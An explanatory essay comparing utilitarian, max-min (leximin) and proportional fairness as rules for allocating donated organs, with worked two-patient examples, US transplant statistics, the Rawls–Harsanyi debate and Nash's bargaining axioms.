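# Max-min and proportional fairness in organ allocation, and what each needs to know about individual utilities

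## The allocation problem and three ways to choose who gets the organ

Organ allocation is the process of choosing which patient receives a donated organ. Donors supply far fewer organs than patients need, so any allocation rule also determines who goes without. Researchers in several fields have studied how to divide something scarce among people who would benefit from it by different amounts, and three of their rules recur in work on transplantation. Under the utilitarian rule, the allocator picks the allocation with the largest total benefit. Under max-min fairness, which political philosophers associate with John Rawls and engineers with the design of communication networks, the allocator makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Under proportional fairness, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, a change is an improvement only when the relative gains outweigh the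 relative losses. All three rules require a number for how well off each person would be.

### The shortage

Kidneys are the most commonly transplanted organ, but far more people have kidney failure than receive a transplant. *Organ Allocation and Transplantation* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) compares the 27,574 kidney transplants performed in the United States in 2025 with more than 500,000 people on dialysis, which filters the blood when kidneys fail, and more than 130,000 new cases of kidney failure a year. The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026) lists 557,869 Americans on dialysis and 97,059 on the waiting list for a kidney on 3 April 2026, so fewer than one dialysis patient in five is on the list. An allocation rule can only choose among people whom a transplant hospital has already agreed to register.

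About 6,500 of the year's kidneys came from living donors, who mostly give to a relative or friend. The allocation problem concerns the other 21,000 or so, which came from people who had died. That supply is hard to increase because only about one death in a hundred happens in circumstances that leave the organs usable. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) reports 16,550 deceased donors for 2025, down 2.5% and the first fall in more than a decade. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is a nonprofit that runs much of the American matching system under a federal contract.) Every country except Iran forbids paying donors for kidneys, so they can't be rationed by price, as most scarce goods are, and have to be allocated by a written rule.

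Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, followed adults who joined the American kidney waiting list between 2019 and 2021. Three years after joining, 32.4% had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 12.9% from a living donor, while 28.2% were still waiting, 6.7% had died and 19.8% had left the list for some other reason. In 2024 alone, 3,743 candidates came off the list because they had died and another 4,901 because they had become too sick for the operation. Dialysis can keep kidney patients alive for years, but nothing works as well for people with a failing liver or heart. American surgeons transplanted 12,344 livers in 2025, while liver failure kills more than 50,000 people a year in the United States.

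### How an organ reaches a patient

The transplant waiting list is closer to a pool than a single queue, as UNOS explains in *Is it really a list?* Hospitals register their patients in a national database. When a donor's organs become available, one of about 55 regional nonprofits, the organ procurement organisations, enters the donor's details. Software then excludes patients whose blood type, body size or antibodies rule out a match and ranks the rest, using a formula that differs by organ and may count waiting time, urgency, distance and expected benefit. Each organ therefore gets a new ranked list, the "match run". Starting at the top, the procurement organisation usually sends provisional offers for several patients at once, and each transplant team has an hour to reply. It then makes firm offers in rank order among those who express interest. If a team declines, the offer moves to the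 next patient until someone accepts or the organ is no longer usable.

Refusals are very common. For kidneys transplanted in 2024, Ashlagi and Roth report a median of 6 offers per donor in the best fifth by quality and 181 in the worst group. They also cite an estimate of roughly 38 million refused offers over 2022 and 2023, which came from about 881,000 decisions because a hospital often turns a kidney down for many of its patients at once. Hospitals differ considerably in how selective they are. In ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), the kidney specialist Ali Husain mentions a large study that found about a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a transplant. Procurement organisations also sometimes bypass the ranking, in principle to place a kidney that would otherwise go unused. HCPLive (2026), a medical news site, reports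 that 4,595 kidneys went out of sequence in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants from deceased donors.

The theory mostly leaves all this out and assumes the allocator gives the organ directly to a patient. That is a reasonable place to start, as long as one remembers that the real allocator only makes offers.

### Two patients and one organ

A small example in *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation* (Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri, 2020) shows how the three rules differ. This doctoral dissertation argues for proportional fairness in organ allocation, as does *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules* (Hasankhani and Khademi, 2022), a later journal article he wrote with his adviser, Amin Khademi.

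One organ is available and two patients could use it. The first patient is sicker and will live 1 year without the organ and 2 years with it. The second will live 3 years without it and 5 years with it.

A person's *utility* is a number measuring how well off that person is under a given allocation, and a *utility function* maps allocations to those numbers. Here utility is years of life, so the sick patient's utility function has the value 2 if she gets the organ and 1 if she does not. Transplant researchers often prefer the *quality-adjusted life-year*, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Five years at a score of 0.8 make 4 QALYs. The example leaves out quality and counts all the years a patient has left, including those she would have had without the transplant. One could just as well count only the years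 the transplant adds.

The *utility set* contains every combination of utilities that the available resources can produce. With the sick patient's years listed first, the allocator can reach (2, 3) by giving her the organ, (1, 5) by giving it to the healthy patient, and (1, 3) by throwing it away. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Throwing the organ away is not Pareto efficient, because either patient could have gained years from it without the other losing any. This also happens in practice. Lentine and colleagues report that 29.3% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered for transplant in 2024 went unused. Some of them surely would have helped no one, but Husain thinks certain kidneys from older, sicker donors can still be better than dialysis for the right patient.

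Pareto efficiency doesn't settle the harder choice between (2, 3) and (1, 5), since both are efficient and moving from either one to the other hurts somebody.

Nobody can cut a heart in half, but an allocator can divide the *chance* of getting it. Suppose the sick patient wins the organ in a lottery with probability *p*, and the healthy patient gets it otherwise. Their average, or expected, years of life are then

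- sick patient: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*
- healthy patient: 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*

As *p* runs from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a straight line from (1, 5) to (2, 3), and every point on the line is Pareto efficient. Along it, each extra percentage point of probability for the sick patient adds 0.01 years for her and takes 0.02 years from the healthy patient.

This step assumes that an even chance of one year or two is worth exactly as much as eighteen months for certain, and not everyone facing the gamble would agree. After the draw, one patient has the organ and the other does not, so neither lives for the average time. It may help to imagine a hundred such pairs of patients and a hundred organs, where *p* is the share of organs that go to the sick patients.

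Now for the rules.

The **utilitarian** rule maximizes the total, (1 + *p*) + (5 − 2*p*) = 6 − *p*. This is largest when *p* is 0, so the healthy patient gets the organ for certain, because it adds two years to the healthy patient's life and only one to the sick patient's. The sick patient then lives 1 year and the healthy one 5, for a total of 6.

**Max-min fairness** maximizes the expected years of whichever patient has fewer. That is always the sick patient, because her 1 + *p* would equal the healthy patient's 5 − 2*p* only at *p* = 4/3, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The allocator therefore sets *p* = 1 and gives her the organ. She lives 2 years and the healthy patient lives 3, for a total of 5.

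**Proportional fairness.** What counts here is the percentage change in each person's utility. Start from an even lottery, *p* = 0.5, where the sick patient expects 1.5 years and the healthy patient 4. One more percentage point for her raises her utility by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67%, and lowers the healthy patient's by 0.02/4, or 0.5%. Her relative gain is larger, so the allocator should carry on in that direction. Start instead from certainty for the sick patient, at 2 years and 3 years, and take one percentage point away from her. She loses 0.5% and the healthy patient gains about 0.67%, so the allocator has gone too far. The balance point lies somewhere between, and the quickest way to find it is to maximise the product of the two utilities:

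(1 + *p*)(5 − 2*p*) = 5 + 3*p* − 2*p*²

The slope of this expression is 3 − 4*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.75. The sick patient then has a 75% chance of getting the organ and expects 1.75 years, while the healthy patient expects 3.5, for a total of 5.25. Any change in *p* from this point raises one patient's utility by the same percentage that it lowers the other's. For instance, giving the organ to the healthy patient with certainty would raise that patient's utility by 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and lower the sick patient's by 0.75/1.75, also about 43%.

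| Rule | Sick patient's chance of the organ | Sick patient's expected years | Healthy patient's expected years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Proportional fairness | 75% | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| Max-min fairness | 100% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri finds the ordering of the totals encouraging and places proportional fairness midway between the other two rules. That is a little generous in this example, because the total of 5.25 is only a quarter of the way from 5 to 6, and the lottery strongly favours the patient whom max-min fairness would also favour.

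Proportional fairness depends on the lottery in a way that the other two rules do not. Without a lottery, the allocator must choose between (1, 5) and (2, 3). Switching from the first to the second raises the sick patient's utility by 100% and lowers the healthy patient's by 40%. Switching back lowers the sick patient's utility by 50% and raises the healthy patient's by about 67%. The percentage changes add up to a gain in both directions, so neither allocation is proportionally fair, and the allocator could keep switching between them. Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri makes the same point in bargaining terms by noting that Nash's problem has no solution here when the organ is indivisible.

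### Where the four numbers come from

These calculations use four figures, 1, 2, 3 and 5, which are given in the example. In a hospital they would be forecasts, and doctors could check only one of the two forecasts for each patient. If the healthy patient gets the organ, his doctors will eventually learn how long he lived with it, but never how long he would have lived without it.

Registries record how earlier patients fared. Lentine and colleagues report that five years after a kidney transplant from a deceased donor, 95.5% of recipients aged 18 to 34 were alive, against 69.8% of those aged 65 or over. But these are averages over groups of people whom doctors had already judged fit for surgery, and they don't show how long this particular 66-year-old will live. Quality of life is even harder to estimate. When Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri moved from the toy example to a simulation of the American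 heart list, the data for quality adjustment were not available, so the analysis used unadjusted years of life.

Small errors in the forecasts can change the answer. Suppose the healthy patient would live 4 years with the organ instead of 5. The expected total is now 5 years whoever gets it, so the utilitarian rule no longer favours either patient. Under proportional fairness, the sick patient's chance of getting the organ rises from 75% to 100%. The max-min answer doesn't change. An allocator using the utilitarian rule or proportional fairness would need to know before the operation whether the right figure was 4 years or 5, and the example doesn't explain how to find that out.

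## Max-min fairness and priority to the worst-off

An allocation is max-min fair if nobody's share can rise without lowering the share of someone who has the same or less. Formally, let *u* be a point in the utility set, where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility. The point is max-min fair if every other point in the set that gives some person *i* more than *u*ᵢ also gives less to some person *j* for whom *u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ. In the two-patient example, giving the organ to the sick patient leads to (2, 3), which is max-min fair. The healthy patient can get more than 3 years only if the sick patient, who has 2, gets less.

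People often shorten the rule to "maximise the minimum", which is weaker and can leave a lot of waste.

### Four patients and 24 hours

Suppose a hospital has 24 hours of physiotherapy a week for four transplant patients. Ana can use 2 hours, Ben 7, Carla 8 and Dev 15. Ben and Carla can only exercise in the hospital pool, which is open 10 hours a week and takes one person at a time. Assume an hour does everyone the same amount of good, so hours can stand in for utility.

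The lowest share cannot exceed 2 hours, because Ana has no use for a third. An allocator who looks only at the minimum could therefore give everyone 2 hours and leave the other 16 unused. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, describes the same problem in deciding where to put public services. If one client lives far from every possible site, maximising the worst service means doing the best for that client and leaves every other decision open. Standard software then returns one of the tied solutions at random, possibly one that could be improved without making anyone worse off. The same could easily happen with a waiting list. A patient whose antibodies rule out every donor may have the lowest utility under every allocation, and maximising the minimum would then not settle how to treat anyone else.

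The remedy is to compare allocations by their lowest utilities, then, if those tie, by their second lowest, and so on. Economists call this lexicographic rule *leximin*, and "max-min fairness" refers to it from here on.

For a resource that can be divided freely, a simple filling procedure finds the answer. Raise everyone's share from zero at the same speed. When someone has all they can use, or runs into some other limit, freeze their share and carry on with the rest. In the example:

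1. All four rise to 2 hours, which uses 8. Ana has all she wants, so her share freezes.
2. Ben, Carla and Dev rise to 5 hours, which brings the total to 17. Ben and Carla now fill the pool's 10 hours, so both freeze.
3. Dev rises alone until the last 7 hours run out, and ends with 12.

The result is 2, 5, 5 and 12. Dev gets more than Ben, but cutting Dev's share would help no one, because Ben and Carla cannot get more time in the pool. Ben could gain time only by taking it from Carla, who has the same amount. Engineers use this procedure to share the capacity of network links.

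Organs can't be divided the way hours can, so sometimes no allocation meets the formal definition of max-min fairness. Suppose there is one organ and two identical patients, each of whom will live 10 years with it and die at once without it. The allocation (10, 0) is not max-min fair, because the second patient could gain by taking from someone who has more, and (0, 10) fails for the same reason. Leximin ranks the two allocations equally. A fair coin gives each patient 5 expected years, which satisfies the definition. Once lotteries make the utility set convex, the definition and leximin pick the same allocation.

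### Rawls, Sen, and Kalai and Smorodinsky

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) defends a form of max-min fairness that he calls the difference principle: social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. He proposes it for the rules of a society, not for hospitals, and argues that people would choose it if they had to agree on those rules without knowing their own place in the society.

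The principle covers the "basic structure", meaning a society's major institutions. It compares typical members of social classes by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by their utility. Rawls thinks any rational person wants primary goods, whatever else they want. He assumes that everyone's physical needs fall within the normal range in order to set aside questions of health care. Shenoy and Martin (1983) note in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* that he classes health as a natural good, which the basic structure influences but does not directly control.

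There is a further mismatch, and I think it matters more than the question of scope.

Rawls describes a cooperating society in which the prospects of the better-off help raise those of the worst-off, for instance when entrepreneurs' incentives lead to better jobs for workers, so justice is not a matter of "shuffling about a fixed stock of goods". Organs from deceased donors, however, are very nearly a fixed stock, and giving a heart to one patient does nothing for the one who goes without. Rawls mentions the lexicographic version of his principle but doubts it will ever be needed, because he expects there will always be some way to help the worst-off as well.

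The economist Amartya Sen had set out that lexicographic version in a 1970 book, which Rawls cites. In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture, Sen argued that utilitarian, total-utility and Rawlsian equality all have serious limitations. He objected to judging equality by primary goods such as income, because a disabled person with the same income as everyone else can do less with it, and an index of income misses this difference. Anyone who applies max-min fairness to patients already accepts this objection, because they compare how people fare rather than what they own.

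The version of max-min fairness used in much of operations research comes from a different source, a solution to two-person bargaining problems that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Each party's ideal is the most they could get if the other party's interests did not count. The solution gives both parties the same fraction of their ideals and makes that fraction as large as possible. Alvin Roth showed that this can be wasteful with three or more people, as Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) explain in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. Suppose two patients compete for a heart while a third needs a liver that neither of them can use. Equal fractions would limit the third patient to a 50% chance of the liver, because the other two can't both have more than a 50% chance of the heart. Haruo Imai's lexicographic extension avoids this waste by letting the third patient's fraction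 rise to 100%.

According to Cao and colleagues, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis use this normalised rule in their 2011 work on the price of fairness, the share of total utility that a fair rule gives up. They maximise the lowest ratio of a person's utility to the most that person could get, then the second lowest, and so on. When everyone's maximum is the same, plain and normalised max-min fairness give the same allocation. If utilities only express preferences, one can rescale them to make the maxima equal without losing anything. Cao and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for QALYs, because a year is meant to count the same whoever lives it. The two versions can therefore give different allocations in transplantation. For the two patients in the example, normalising lowers the sick patient's chance of the organ from 100% to 56%, at which point each patient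 expects 78% of their maximum.

### The patient who gains almost nothing

In a variant of the example, the sick patient will live 1 year without the organ and 1.01 years with it, a gain of about four days. The healthy patient will live 3 years without it and 30 with it. Plain max-min fairness still gives the organ to the sick patient, because this raises the shorter of the two survival times from 1 year to 1.01. The 27 years that the healthy patient loses don't affect the choice.

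Kenneth Arrow raised this objection soon after Rawls's book appeared. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. A maximin principle would apparently require them. Chen and Hooker (2021) give the algebra in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a budget of 100 units covers ten patients. Nine of them gain one QALY per unit, and the tenth, who has an incurable disease, gains a hundredth of one. Equalising utilities gives each patient about 0.92 QALYs and uses 92 of the 100 units on the tenth patient. Without that patient, the other nine could have had about 11 QALYs each.

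A cap on what any one person may consume limits the damage, provided the allocator follows the full lexicographic rule. With a cap of 10 units, the tenth patient gets 0.1 QALYs and the others get 10 each. An allocator who maximized only the minimum could instead hold everyone to 0.1 QALYs and leave 89 units unused. Transplantation has a natural cap, since a patient can use only one heart at a time. But a large group of patients who each gain very little could still absorb most of the supply.

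In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist and utilitarian John Harsanyi illustrates the objection with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two.

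That verdict depends on how utility is measured. Suppose the drug would give the healthy patient 40 years and the cancer patient three months, and either would die within days without it. The lowest utility is then about zero whoever gets the drug, so leximin compares the second-lowest utilities, 40 years and three months, and picks the healthy patient. Harsanyi reaches the opposite result by treating the cancer patient as worse off whatever the doctor does. A lottery that equalises expected years also favours the cancer patient, giving them a 99.4% chance of getting the drug. The four-day example is clearer because the sick patient there is worse off with or without the organ.

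Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi answered that the example could be restated as a national policy on whether scarce medical resources should go first to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this would affect several hundred thousand people. For organs, Harsanyi's argument is stronger, because the rules for the American kidney waiting list are large-scale policy. Rawls's reply defends his own theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to allocate organs by max-min fairness.

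### Ways to limit the claim

One response is to compare what patients gain from the organ, ignoring the years they would have lived without it. The table gives the sick patient's chance of receiving the organ under four versions of the rule, with a lottery allowed.

| What the allocator equalises, as far as possible | Original example (1→2 against 3→5) | Four-day example (1→1.01 against 3→30) |
|---|---|---|
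| Years of life | 100% | 100% |
| Years of life, as a share of each patient's maximum | 56% | 1% |
| Years gained | 67% | 99.96% |
| Years gained, as a share of each patient's maximum gain | 50% | 50% |

Switching to gains barely changes the four-day case. To equalise expected gains, the allocator must give the highest chance of getting the organ to the patient who would benefit least, so a patient with a tiny benefit is still almost certain to get it.

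Normalising helps, though in an odd way. If the allocator normalises total years, the sick patient's chance drops to 1% because she already has 99% of the few years she could have. If it normalises gains, as in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with life without a transplant as the fallback, the forecasts cancel out and two patients competing for one organ always get a coin toss. Chen and Hooker object to equalising fractions in general, because the rule could direct treatment to people with colds to bring them to the same fraction of their health potential as people with chronic kidney failure.

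Another response is to give priority only to patients who lack enough, say those with less than five years of remaining life, and to maximise total benefit above that threshold. This limits the priority of the worst-off, but it doesn't help with patients who can never reach the threshold. The four-day patient stays below five years with or without the organ, so she keeps her absolute priority. The allocator could count only patients whom the organ would bring above the threshold, but then she has no claim, and neither does a patient who would go from one year to four.

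Chen and Hooker describe a different kind of threshold, which Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed for health care in 2000. It depends on the gap between people. If two patients' utilities lie within a distance Δ of each other, the allocator follows the max-min rule, and if they lie further apart, the allocator maximises the sum. In the form Chen and Hooker give, the score of an allocation is

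- *u*₁ + *u*₂, if the utilities differ by Δ or more
- 2 × min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ, if they differ by less

Without a lottery, the sick patient in the original example gets the organ if Δ is more than 2 years. In the four-day example, she gets it only if Δ is more than about 29 years. Chen and Hooker favor Δ because it has a practical meaning, and a committee could conceivably debate its value. But with more than two people, the score does not depend on the exact utilities of anyone in the priority group except the worst-off person.

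*Priority weighting*, or prioritarianism, gives benefits to worse-off people a finite extra weight rather than absolute priority. Suppose a year for the worse-off patient counts *k* times as much as a year for the better-off one. In the original example, the sick patient gains one year and the other patient gains two, so the sick patient gets the organ if *k* is more than 2. In the four-day example, *k* would have to exceed 2,700. As *k* grows without limit, priority weighting becomes plain max-min fairness.

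Priority weighting seems the most convincing of these replies, since it keeps the appeal of helping the worst-off and drops the part that almost no one will defend. But someone has to choose *k*, and Chen and Hooker say it is unclear how to pick a suitable value for weights of this kind. Priority weighting also requires the allocator to know how much each patient gains. Rawls thought it an advantage of the difference principle that it requires only identifying the worst-off and knowing which arrangement is better for them.

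### Sickest now, or shortest life

Even that modest requirement is hard to meet, because people disagree about which patient is worst off. So far we have taken it to be the patient with the fewest years left to live. This is roughly the idea behind *sickest-first* allocation, which gives priority to patients who will soon die without an organ. One could equally well compare whole lives. On the *fair innings* view, everyone should have an equal chance of a full lifespan, and the worst-off patient is the one who stands to die youngest.

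If the sick patient in the original example is 70 and the healthy patient is 25, the sick patient will die at 71 without the organ or 72 with it, and the healthy one at 28 or 30. Max-min fairness over whole lives gives the organ to the healthy patient, because the earlier death then comes at 30 instead of 28. If the ages are reversed, the sick patient will die at 26 or 27 and the healthy one at 73 or 75, so the organ goes to the sick patient. The rule and the medical forecasts are the same in both cases, so the ages alone change who gets the organ.

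The usual argument for treating the sickest first is that they can't wait, whereas a healthier patient has three years in which another organ may turn up, so treating the sick patient now might save both. This works well when the shortage is temporary, but in a permanent shortage the next organ goes to whoever is sickest by then. The healthier patient may have to become very ill before getting a transplant, which may then do less good. Being close to death this month is also a poor guide to how someone's life has gone. A 75-year-old in intensive care may have had a long and healthy life, while a 30-year-old who is stable on dialysis may have been ill since childhood.

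That last patient is also a problem for fair innings if it counts only years lived. Counting QALYs already lived would take a childhood spent in hospital into account, but it would require a record of each patient's past quality of life, which no registry is likely to have. Age alone is much easier to establish than urgency, which depends on a forecast of survival without a transplant.

Opponents of fair innings regard it as age discrimination. They argue that a healthy 72-year-old with ten good years ahead loses something real by dying, and that having already lived 72 good years doesn't make those ten worth less. Defenders answer that everyone passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their whole lives in a way that a rule favouring one race or sex cannot. Strict priority to whoever has lived the fewest years would put a newborn ahead of a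 15-year-old, but many people who accept the general idea of fair innings would choose the teenager.

Under fair innings, the worst-off patient can still have the strongest claim to an organ however little they would gain from it. If a 5-year-old would gain four days from a heart and a 40-year-old would gain 27 years, strict priority to the shortest life gives the heart to the child.

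## Proportional fairness and the weighing of relative gains

In the four-day example, the organ raises the sick patient's utility by 1%, from 1 year to 1.01, and the healthy patient's by 900%, from 3 years to 30. An allocator who follows max-min fairness still gives it to the sick patient, while one who follows proportional fairness compares the percentages and gives it to the healthy patient.

To state the condition exactly, let *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ be the utilities of *n* people under some allocation, all of them above zero. The allocation is proportionally fair if every other point *u* in the utility set satisfies

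(*u*₁ − *f*₁)/*f*₁ + (*u*₂ − *f*₂)/*f*₂ + … + (*u*ₙ − *f*ₙ)/*f*ₙ ≤ 0

Each term is the percentage change in one person's utility when moving from the fair allocation to an alternative. In the four-day example, the allocation being tested is (1, 30). Switching to (1.01, 3) raises the sick patient's utility by 1% and lowers the healthy patient's by 90%, for a total of −89%. A lottery between the two allocations gives some fraction of −89%, so no alternative has a positive total and (1, 30) is proportionally fair.

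### From percentages to a product

On a convex utility set, the proportionally fair allocation maximizes the sum of the logarithms of utilities.

Suppose first that *f* has the largest sum of logarithms, and pick any other allocation *u*. Because the set is convex, the allocator can move a small fraction *t* of the way from *f* towards *u*, which changes person *i*'s utility to *f*ᵢ + *t*(*u*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ). The slope of log *x* is 1/*x*, so at the start of the move that person's logarithm changes at the rate (*u*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)/*f*ᵢ. Adding these rates over everyone gives the sum in the definition. That sum must be zero or less, because if it were positive, a small enough move would raise the sum of logarithms above its maximum.

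Now suppose that *f* meets the condition. The logarithm of any positive number *x* is at most *x* − 1. Setting *x* = *u*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ gives log *u*ᵢ − log *f*ᵢ ≤ (*u*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)/*f*ᵢ. By the condition, the right-hand sides sum to at most zero over all *n* people, so no *u* has a larger sum of logarithms than *f*. This second step does not use convexity.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the allocation that maximises the sum of log utilities also maximises the product of utilities. That is why maximising (1 + *p*)(5 − 2*p*) gave the 75% lottery for the original two patients.

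### How much extra weight the worse-off get

The slope of the logarithm is 1/*u*, so a small gain counts in inverse proportion to what the person already has. An extra month for someone who expects 1 year counts about five times as much as an extra month for someone who expects 5. Going from 1 year to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

Proportional fairness is priority weighting with the weight *k* set to the ratio of the two people's utilities. In the four-day example, *k* is 30 when the healthy patient expects 30 years and the sick patient expects 1. The sick patient would need a *k* above 2,700 to get the organ.

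Proportional fairness does not require choosing *k*, but it does depend on the choice of the logarithm. The name comes from a 1998 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly and two colleagues, who were studying how to share the capacity of data networks. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, places the rule in a family introduced by Mo and Walrand, in which a small gain is weighted in proportion to 1/*u*^α. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the maximum total; α = 1 gives proportional fairness; and as α grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness.

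The sick patient's chance of the organ depends heavily on the exponent α. In the original example, it is 17% if α is ½, 75% if α is 1, and 100% if α is about 1.7 or more. Being somewhere in the middle is a weak reason for choosing exactly 1. A theory of bargaining nearly fifty years older than Kelly's paper provides a better one.

### Nash's four axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect to get when they can both gain by cooperating in more than one way. In his example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each of them. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up everything except the box, and Jack gives up everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and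 no other deal gives a larger product. The percentage test gives the same result. If Bill kept the ball, his gain would rise by 2/12, or 17%, and Jack's would fall by 1/5, or 20%.

Nash listed conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and proved that only maximizing the product of gains meets them all. Later writers usually count four conditions, each with implications for patients.

*Pareto efficiency* rules out discarding an organ that either patient could use.

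*Symmetry* means that if swapping the two people leaves the set of possibilities unchanged, both get the same. Two patients with identical forecasts get equal chances, whatever their names or incomes. As Cao and colleagues put it, the solution doesn't distinguish between people unless the model does. The two patients therefore get equal chances even if one has waited six years and the other six weeks, as long as the utilities leave out waiting time.

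*Invariance to scale* means that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number leaves the chosen allocation unchanged. Nash derived utilities from people's choices among gambles, which don't fix a unit, so a utility of 12 for one person isn't meaningfully larger than a utility of 5 for another. An allocator could therefore count one patient's life in months and another's in years without changing the allocation.

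*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that a fair allocation remain the fair one when other options are removed. Suppose a new regulation caps the sick patient's chance of the organ at 80% and leaves the healthy patient's alone. Her fair chance was 75%, which the cap still allows, so it stays the same. The normalised max-min rule violates this axiom when it compares shares of each patient's maximum. The cap lowers the sick patient's maximum from 2 years to 1.8, which reduces her chance from 56% to 47%, even though the cap only removed chances above 80%.

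In his proof, Nash rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For the two patients, this means dividing her years by 1.75 and his by 3.5, after which the utilities from every lottery between them add up to 2. No point of a convex set can have a sum above 2 after this rescaling, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. Nash can therefore enclose the set in a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side on the line where the sum is 2. If every point in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the real set removes only irrelevant alternatives, and undoing the rescaling doesn't change which outcome is chosen.

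Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom that critics attack most. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with an axiom that nobody should lose when their own possibilities improve, which Nash's solution can violate. Surgeons can sometimes split a liver between two patients, so imagine two people who will die immediately without a transplant. Either would live 10 years with the whole liver, and each would live 7.5 years with a part. Splitting it gives the largest product of years gained. Suppose a better technique makes the split worth 10 years to the first patient and 7 to the second. The product rises from 56.25 to 70, so the new split is the proportionally fair allocation, and the second patient loses half a year. A lottery between the new split and giving the second patient the whole liver could have kept the first patient at an average of 7.5 years and raised the second to 7.75.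 Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each an average of about 7.7 years.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Nash set both people's utilities to zero at the outcome where they fail to cooperate, which later writers call the *disagreement point*. At that point, Bill and Jack would each keep their own belongings. If the utilities there are *d*₁ and *d*₂ instead of zero, the solution maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), the product of the gains from agreeing.

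If the original two patients fail to agree, presumably nobody gets the organ, and she lives 1 year and he lives 3. A lottery that gives her the organ with probability *p* has an expected gain of *p* years for her and 2(1 − *p*) for him. The product of these gains, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is a half. The 75% lottery comes from multiplying total years instead, which treats immediate death as the result of disagreement, although neither patient would die immediately without the organ.

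Taken literally, Nash's argument supports a coin toss whenever two patients need the same organ, as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution does. Anyone who prefers the 75% lottery needs some other reason for setting zero utility at death, perhaps that all the years a person has left should count.

### Equal budgets

Weighted proportional fairness multiplies each person's percentage change by a weight *w*ᵢ before adding the changes up. The fair allocation then maximises *w*₁ log *u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *u*ₙ.

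In his model of a data network, Kelly interprets a user's weight as the total amount they pay. Every link has a price per unit of traffic, and a user's rate is their weight divided by the total price of the links along their route. Prices rise on crowded links until the traffic fits within their capacity. *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities* (2025) gives a similar result for a market with fixed budgets, where the equilibrium maximises the product of the buyers' utilities, each raised to the power of that buyer's budget.

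The idea carries over to transplants if patients spend tokens on chances of receiving organs. Suppose there is one heart and one kidney. Aisha needs the heart, Boris needs the kidney, and Chen needs both. Each patient has one token, and their utility is their chance of getting what they need. If a guaranteed heart or kidney costs 1.5 tokens, Aisha and Boris each buy a two-thirds chance. The pair costs 3 tokens, so Chen buys a one-third chance of getting both. Both organs are then fully used, and the product of the three chances is as large as possible.

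Max-min fairness would give all three patients a one-half chance, and an allocator maximising the total would give Chen nothing. Under proportional fairness, Chen gets a smaller chance than the others because Chen's operation uses two organs that other people want. A committee that thinks this unjust could give Chen a second token, which would raise the price of each organ to 2 tokens and give all three patients a one-half chance.

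Kelly goes further and lets users pick their own weights. If each user maximises their own utility minus what they pay, the network settles where total utility, less the cost of congestion, is largest. The operator never needs to know anyone's utility, because users' payments reveal enough of it. That would be very useful in transplantation, but it relies on money having other uses. Patients would give up nothing else by spending tokens that buy only organs, so anyone free to choose a weight would ask for the largest one. Kelly allows weights without payment in a network of "co-operative users", which doesn't describe people competing for a heart.

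When everyone has the same budget, nobody has reason to envy anyone else, since each person could have bought what the others bought. *Price-based Resource Allocation for Edge Computing* (2018) proves that the equilibrium of a market for computing capacity is envy-free, and lists "proportionality" among the equilibrium's other merits.

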